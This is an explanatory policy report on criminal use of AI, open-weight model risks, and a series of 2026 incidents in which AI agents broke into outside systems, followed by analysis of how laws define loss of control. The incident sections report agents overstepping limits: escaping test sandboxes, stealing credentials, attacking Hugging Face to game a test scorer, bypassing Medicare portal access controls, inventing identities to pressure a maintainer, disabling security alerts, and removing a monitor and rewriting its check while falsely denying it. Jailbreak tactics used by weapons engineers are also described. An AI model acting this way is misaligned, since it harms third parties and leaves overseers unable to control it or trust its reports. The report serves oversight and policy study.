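Criminals already use AI and some get caught, so its effect on ordinary crime can be judged from real cases rather than experimental trials. Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and has described several cases that fit. In August 2025 it reported on a man who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) for $400 to $1,200 a copy and apparently could not have written it without Claude.

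The 2026 cases are larger. In one, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and broke into at least 14 of them. He worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so other customers paid for his use of AI and his requests blended in with theirs. With Claude's help, he developed a way to exploit an undocumented flaw in website software. He copied about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including data on people's political opinions. He then built a dark web site where anyone could look up people affiliated with the movement he opposed.

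Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used AI to work faster and attack more victims at once. One of them ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and searched their code for passwords developers had left in it. Another used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They often didn't understand the systems they were in. They told the AI agent what they wanted and let it work out how to do it.

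Fraud needs even less skill. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio hired real people for video calls, which would otherwise have exposed the deception.

None of these cases has a comparison group, so nobody knows how much the same criminals would have managed without AI. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had AI agents. The activist may have been a capable programmer. Still, the amount of work one person did is hard to explain without AI, and the ransomware seller fairly clearly used it to do what he otherwise could not.

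### Violent attackers

Few violent attacks are known to have involved AI, and it seems to have added little to them. Police said the American soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. The soldier also had years of military training. Federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. In both attacks, the only person killed was the attacker.

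Anthropic discovered a group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They ran several copies of Claude at once and assigned each a task, such as writing code, doing research or checking another copy's work. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the engineers got others through by hiding the purpose and splitting the work across sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. They already had the hardware and the expertise to use it, and they used AI in place of the programmers they lacked. Closing their accounts may not end the programme, because they had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

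Violent groups also learn a lot from each other. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread from conflict zones so far, not AI knowledge.

### Why open-weight models matter most

Almost every case above came to light because the criminals used a company's servers. No company monitors an open-weight model running on a private machine, and its user can also remove the safeguards, though these models often have few to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received.

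Closed models have weaknesses too, and one jailbreak prompted a government directive in June 2026 (see the section on export controls). A company can repair a closed model's safeguards after such a failure, but it cannot repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder. The institute also recognises the benefits of open models, which people can adapt cheaply and run without sending private data to anyone.

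How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the average gap in general ability was about four months in the first part of 2026.

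Suppose a company releases a closed model in January with a perfect safeguard against helping hackers. If open models lag closed ones by six to seven months, an open model about as good at hacking will arrive in July or August, and attackers can use that instead. The safeguard will have delayed the misuse by about half a year, and its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). A gap of six to seven months would put an open equivalent in October or early November, but that gap is an average across models and tests, so it cannot date the arrival of an equivalent to any particular model. A government that relies on the safeguards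 of closed models should still expect that protection to last months, not years.

The delay also lasts only until a less guarded model can do the task. The reseller that sent refused biology questions elsewhere needed only a model that was good enough and would answer. Anthropic says it launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, but that does not protect anyone from a less guarded model with similar knowledge. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind the leading closed models in biology as well.

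A developer deciding whether to publish a model may ask how much danger it adds to what is already available. Reflection made its comparison with Kimi K3 to answer this question. The question is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the last one, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing.

### Attack and defence

The models that help attackers find flaws in software also help its owners find and fix them. One suspected ShinyHunters member claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies he had also broken into and extorted. Defenders can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every user. If they get a strong model months before attackers do, they can remove many flaws before an open model can find them. This is the best argument for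 restricting a model at first, even if the restriction cannot last.

The advantage disappears if fixes reach users slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so they revealed flaws that people's browsers still had. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and a browser maker can respond by shipping its fixes sooner. But hospitals and power companies with old equipment cannot always install updates so quickly.

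Defence is harder in biology than in software because a vaccine can take many months to develop and distribute. AI may shorten that time. In November 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Sella Nevo, the director of RAND's AI centre, argues for building such defences now, before anyone knows how fast AI's abilities will advance or who will try to exploit them first.

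## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of several outside organisations, and agents in a British government test tried to deceive real people. The known damage was small, but the incidents alarmed governments because no person had chosen the targets and several victims didn't know about the break-ins until a developer told them, in one case almost three months later. Most of the facts come from the organisations that ran the tests, and outsiders have checked only some of these facts.

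### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials (passwords and digital keys). The company found no tampering with the models and data that the public downloads.

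Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible. It thought the attacker might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, so it seems to have mistaken a loss of control for misuse. When its staff tried to analyse the intruder's activity with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

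On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that it had been testing their hacking ability internally. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and recover hidden text called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also tried to keep them off the internet, but this failed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

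OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller chronology. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages for other agents. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had an improvised message board again. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the others. Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, another AI cloud platform. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

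Accounts differ on who alerted OpenAI. The company dates its own security alert to 19 July and says its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. But Martin (2026) wrote in the New York Times report *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face "weeks later". "Weeks" is hard to fit with the dates, because OpenAI made its public statement only 11 days after the discovery of the credentials. On either account, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, since it announced it three days before OpenAI's alert.

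METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

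Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. But they had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack could not have improved their results.

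METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover how much damage the agents did, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what happened outside that one week. The public still depends on OpenAI and Hugging Face for answers to those questions.

### The three organisations that Anthropic found

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to find a flag on a fictional network and told it that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran it.

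Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its chain of thought that the company was real, but it carried on.

The AI model Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for programmers. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

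An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application. It later identified the target as real and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. Irregular also reported a similar case to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, again because a fictional target had the same name as a real one.

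### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and run it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, across 10 runs, that agents took on the live internet, outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, which means that none of them had broken out of a closed system. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

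In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

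AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked, so the activity had gone on for up to three days. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August. It also told GitHub, the website where the agent had posted its code, before publishing the report.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents what they must not do online, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task look impossible by permitted means. These mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the information they needed.

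### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case began when OpenAI gave an agent an ordinary research question about public spending on medical care, to test how well its models could look up answers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then bypassed the access controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).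 The portal holds national totals, not patients' records, and neither OpenAI nor the government found any sign that the agent had seen personal data. Albanese warned that the agent might also have affected three other health-related government websites.

The Australian government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led it to search old test runs. On 1 September the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). OpenAI sent an email on 10 September to a public mailbox for tips about security flaws. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare opened it the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. Albanese made it public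 in New York on 23 September.

OpenAI said it had spent the weeks after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported. The government is responsible for part of the later delay, because its agencies took more than a week to pass on an email they already had. In November, Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The section on liability discusses whether anyone committed an offence.

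### Later disclosures

Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had known about the takeover but had not disclosed it because the company did not consider it a security incident. On 16 September, OpenAI published six further cases under a new reporting framework and cautioned that they did not show how often its models misbehave. Two days later, Google admitted that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May.

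In mid-October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the four incidents "critical" but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened.

On 20 October OpenAI described two much more recent cases, both from internal programming work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the first to 3 October. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had earlier been told not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat system, and treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The monitoring software kept recording, but its warnings no longer reached anyone.

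In the second case, on 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was adapting a program to match an existing model program. It removed a safety monitor because the existing program had none, despite an earlier instruction never to disable monitoring. It also rewrote a check that confirmed the monitor was present to require that the monitor be absent. When the user asked, the agent falsely denied having removed the monitor.

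Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the agents had weakened monitoring in the code they were editing, not the monitoring of themselves, according to Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026). Headlines announcing that the agents had disabled their own monitoring overstated what happened, though Williams added that he was still concerned. OpenAI wrote that it had no satisfying explanation yet. It has suggested that the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much eagerness to finish the task, but it is also testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight and look for excuses to do so.

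### Were these systems rogue?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, rejects the idea that the Hugging Face agents acted on their own. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he describes "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". He was arguing against a bill on government powers to shut down AI, days after OpenAI's first statement, so he could not yet consider the independent investigation or the Australian case. Others suspected marketing, including the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

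*A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column from the same period, takes the opposite view and argues that few people were ready to accept the implications of the first publicly known attack that AI agents had designed and carried out themselves. Christiano's comparison with an attempted AI takeover also fits this view.

Thierer is right about the setting. In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases, people had told the agents to break into something and had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

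OpenAI had told its agents to attack the software in the test, but Hugging Face was not part of the test. Some agents noted this in their chains of thought. One described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and continued. Another wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" and took no part. Some agents refused because the attack went beyond their instructions, so it is hard to argue that those that continued were just following instructions.

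Thierer's description fits Anthropic's incidents better. Those models had been falsely assured that nothing they could reach was real, and Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and Opus 4.7's behaviour counts against it because the model continued after recognising a real company.

The AISI case is more mixed. The institute gave its agents internet access and set no explicit limits on how they used it, but nobody asked them to invent people or pressure a stranger. AISI cannot yet tell when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

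Thierer's account does not fit the Medicare agent at all. That agent also ran without the usual public safeguards, but its task was to find statistics, and nobody had told it to attack anything, real or simulated. When it met a refusal, it found a way around it. If a rogue system is one that takes forbidden actions its developer did not intend, this is the clearest of the four examples, even though the Hugging Face attack was far larger. Statutes may define rogue systems differently, as the next section explains.

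None of these incidents involved a lasting escape. In the published accounts, no model copied its own weights to an outside computer, and no agent kept running after its operator stopped the test. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and stayed active for days, but they depended on OpenAI's computers throughout.

The investigators also found no agent with an aim of its own, independent of the task. Anthropic saw no evidence of one in its six runs. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to pass a test and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they did try to falsify records to fool the scorer. However, OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access for the group. In one of the September cases, an unreleased model had written in its own notes that it did "not answer to corporations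 or governments". That model did not break into any system, and the note does not prove that it had a lasting goal.

These conclusions about motive depend heavily on what the models wrote as they worked, which is becoming less informative. In its own tests of Astra, the model family behind the false denial in October, OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought reveals about possible misbehaviour, Fortune (2026) reported. METR wants companies to log every such incident and open the most serious ones to independent investigators. It had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

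## When does the law count an AI system as out of control?

Legislators have not agreed on a single definition of loss of control. California's law, which is in force, counts loss of control as an incident only if it injures or kills someone, and the 2026 break-ins did neither. A bill in the US Congress does not require an injury, but it excludes anything that happens during testing, and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

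### What the laws and bills turn on

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definitions, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, separate risks from incidents. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Evading control therefore counts as a catastrophic risk only if it also threatens harm on that scale.

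A "critical safety incident" must have already happened. Loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury, even a single injury, but the law doesn't define "loss of control". Deception can qualify without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

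The *Frontier Act*, a bill in the House of Representatives (2026), uses much of the same language but drops the injury requirement. Its entry reads "Loss of control of such model".

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. This definition sets no minimum level of harm, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety group Apollo Research, points out how much it could cover. In one example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. This would arguably count as loss of control under the EU code, but not under the *International AI Safety Report*,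 because the company could easily regain control. Such a broad definition does less harm in a code about assessing risks in advance than it would in a law that punishes companies after an incident.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) turns mainly on what the system does and what its developer intended. It lists four kinds of "covered incident":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
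- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

In the bill's examples of such a scenario, a system disobeys its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting, changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

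Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill starts from what a system can do. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything, and a system that powerful is a concern even if it has never disobeyed an instruction. An individual legislator, not the government, introduced the bill, and few such private member's bills become law.

| Measure | Status | What it turns on | Harm needed for loss of control |
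|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Size of harm; conduct in cases of deception | Death or bodily injury |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | People's ability to direct, modify or stop the model | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee on 26 November | The developer's intention and the system's conduct | None |
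| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Private member's bill | Capability | None |

### Definitions from research

Researchers disagree about the term as much as legislators do. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic cost. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

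They put the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage. This is the US government's 2011 threshold for counting a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Based on the damage known so far, every break-in by an AI agent in 2026 was a deviation.

The degrees are supposed to reflect both how severe an incident is and how hard it is to stop, but the researchers used the same cost estimate for both. This hides a difference that matters to governments. An agent that had copied itself to unknown servers and done nothing yet would have caused almost no economic damage, but stopping it would be much more urgent than dealing with a costly error that somebody had already corrected. The researchers acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure.

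*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause the loss. Control is also relative, since one group may lose it while another keeps it.

Staying in control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. OpenAI failed at the second step. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and decided that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.

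Chin and colleagues' definition of losing control helps an investigator find out what failed. It would make a poor legal trigger, because they accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time.

### Applying the Kill Switch Act to Hugging Face

The Kill Switch Act is the best text to test against the Hugging Face break-in because it is the most detailed of the American proposals and does not require an injury. Its drafters probably did not have this case in mind, since the text carries a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Reason nevertheless reported concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

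**Does the conduct qualify?** Nothing published suggests that the agents resisted a shutdown order or caused damage anywhere near $100 million. Concealment is arguable. The agents passed messages to each other in folder names, but perhaps only because that method worked. They also tried to falsify records to fool the test's scorer, but the scorer is not obviously a "monitoring mechanism".

That leaves the loss-of-control scenario, which the conduct probably meets unless the exclusion for testing applies. OpenAI could reply that its agents had the goal it gave them, to solve a hacking test, and that only their methods were unintended. Its technical report calls the break-in a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. This defence is weaker for the agents that abandoned their own tasks to gather access for the group, one of which wrote "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", according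 to OpenAI. The agents had also got round the controls that kept them off the internet and given themselves administrator rights, which is close to the bill's example of changing safety restrictions without permission.

The bill's testing exclusion may not cover what happened at OpenAI. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. OpenAI's test fitted this description as planned. But agents had already got onto the internet in May, and they found another way out on 8 July, the day after OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. That makes it hard to call the environment controlled, especially once the agents were running code on another company's servers.

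The exclusion might still apply, because it also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI planned the test and gave it set tasks and a scorer, and the agents' escape did not change that. If those features are enough to make it structured testing, the controlled-environment condition has no effect on the exclusion, because a test that failed the condition would still be covered. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect, so a judge might limit the phrase to tests with similar precautions. But the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets certain requirements, which implies that some structured testing does not meet them.

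The bill also leaves unclear whether the whole run or only the harmful act has to be outside the test. If it is the whole run, the exclusion covers everything the agents did until OpenAI stopped them. If it is the act, the exclusion ends where the planned test ended and does not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part. The second reading fits the exclusion's purpose better, because developers need to provoke failures in private without treating each one as an emergency, but they do not need permission to break into a stranger's computers. However, the wording does not require that reading, and a company facing a fine would argue for the first.

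**Does the bill cover an unreleased model?** The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The bill's definition of a "covered technology" does not mention release. It includes any AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Broadband Breakfast describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would exclude the prototype, but that condition is part of the bill's definition of a covered company. OpenAI has not published the prototype's cost, but described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

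The company must operate a covered technology, offer "such technology" to third parties, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. "Such technology" makes more sense as a reference to covered technology in general than to one particular model. If it meant one model, the bill would exclude the prototype, which had no customers, but it would also exclude every commercial model released this year, because none of them earned anything last year, and the sponsors can hardly have wanted that. Under the general reading, OpenAI would qualify through the models it sells, and its duties would extend to the models it does not release.

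The bill might also cover the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the attack. That model was on sale, and one agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server, although the version involved had weaker safeguards than the commercial one.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle the doubt about unreleased models, because the bill calls for yearly rules that update its definitions of the companies and technology it covers. The bill does not give the Secretary the same power over the definition of a covered incident, which contains the testing exclusion, so Congress would be wise to fix the exclusion's wording before passing the bill.

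SB 53 is clearer on both points. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a large enough model, whether or not the model has been released. Its exclusion for tests is also narrower, because it covers only evaluations meant to provoke the deception in question, and OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking. But California's law probably doesn't count the largest of these break-ins as a loss of control, because nobody was injured. The break-in probably isn't any other kind of critical safety incident either. It would be one only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, and METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

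### Applying it to the Medicare portal

The agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was looking up figures on the live internet. This was not red-teaming, because there was no controlled environment and nobody was trying to provoke a failure. Whether the task counts as "other structured testing" is less clear. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes it as part of an internal capability evaluation, while OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says its models accessed Australian government sites "during internal training and evaluation". Training is not testing in the ordinary sense, so the exclusion may depend on which of the two the agent was doing, even though the effect on Australia was the same either way.

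The conduct is also harder to fit into the bill than it was in the Hugging Face case. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so the incident falls far below the damage threshold. Nobody has reported that the agent concealed anything or resisted a shutdown. That again leaves a loss-of-control scenario, but the agent's goal was to find statistics, as OpenAI had asked. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", but this does not necessarily mean they pursued a goal it did not intend.

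The bill's example of disobedience does not apply here either, because it refers to instructions from the developer or operator, and this refusal came from an Australian government website. A regulator could argue that getting past the block became a goal in itself, but by that reasoning almost any unwanted step towards a permitted end would count as an unintended goal.

The incident that best matches the ordinary idea of a rogue system is therefore a poor match for the bill. The much smaller October case, in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it, matches better. It happened in everyday programming work, so the testing exclusion does not apply. The agent also clearly subverted a monitoring mechanism, and the bill does not require the monitor to have been watching the agent itself.

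### Why the definition is so hard to write

A definition based on harm is easy to apply. Investigators can count injuries and estimate losses, and trivial errors are excluded. But it applies too late. OpenAI's agents held powerful credentials for another company's live systems for days, and they could have done much more damage than they did. A law that requires an injury or a $100 million loss would not count that access as a loss of control.

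Definitions based on unintended goals can apply before any damage occurs, but they also cover ordinary faults. Developers have long known that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software and instead broke into the testing interface, copied the original and submitted the copy. If a model took a similar shortcut in a customer's project, it could count as pursuing an unintended goal, and the Kill Switch Act would require a report to the government within 15 days. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is broader. Its definition includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", and many software bugs fit that description.

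A test based on capability would let governments act earliest, before a system had done anything wrong, but there is no agreed way to measure the relevant abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed federal framework, which leaves a government agency to develop the methods later with the companies it would be measuring. It also cites a discouraging precedent in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Statutes use computing power and cost because they are easier to measure, but these measures only identify large models and do not show whether anyone has lost control of one.

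The most workable parts of the Kill Switch Act describe specific conduct, such as interfering with a shutdown or gaining access to the model's own weights. An official can apply them without waiting for harm or deciding what counts as a goal. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, partly takes the same approach. It would require developers to report models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Enforcing such rules still requires good records, and proving that a system concealed an "intention" will be difficult as models' written reasoning becomes less informative.

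Legislators could also define reportable incidents separately from those that justify a shutdown. Under the Kill Switch Act, the same covered incident that a company must report can also justify an emergency order to shut its system down. A low threshold is reasonable for reporting, since an unnecessary report wastes only some time. The threshold for a shutdown should be much higher, because switching off a system that hospitals or banks depend on could do serious harm.

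## How does a government find out that a model is dangerous?

A government can test a model before release or learn about the danger from reports after something goes wrong. American developers can refuse the federal tests, and the only state incident-reporting law already in force probably covered neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare intrusion. Bills in Congress would make both tests and reports compulsory, but none has passed.

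### The American order of June 2026

The main federal testing programme is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order is in force, but it places duties only on federal agencies. They must build classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set the level of hacking ability at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model has reached that level.

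A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that gave excellent help with biological weapons but was poor at finding software flaws would not become a covered frontier model, although Biden's 2023 definition would have included it. A hacking benchmark also measures ability, which is only part of the danger. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in July and still did not expect them to attack a company outside the test.

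BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that the administration rejected a May draft of the order that would have given the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The signed order set the limit at 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

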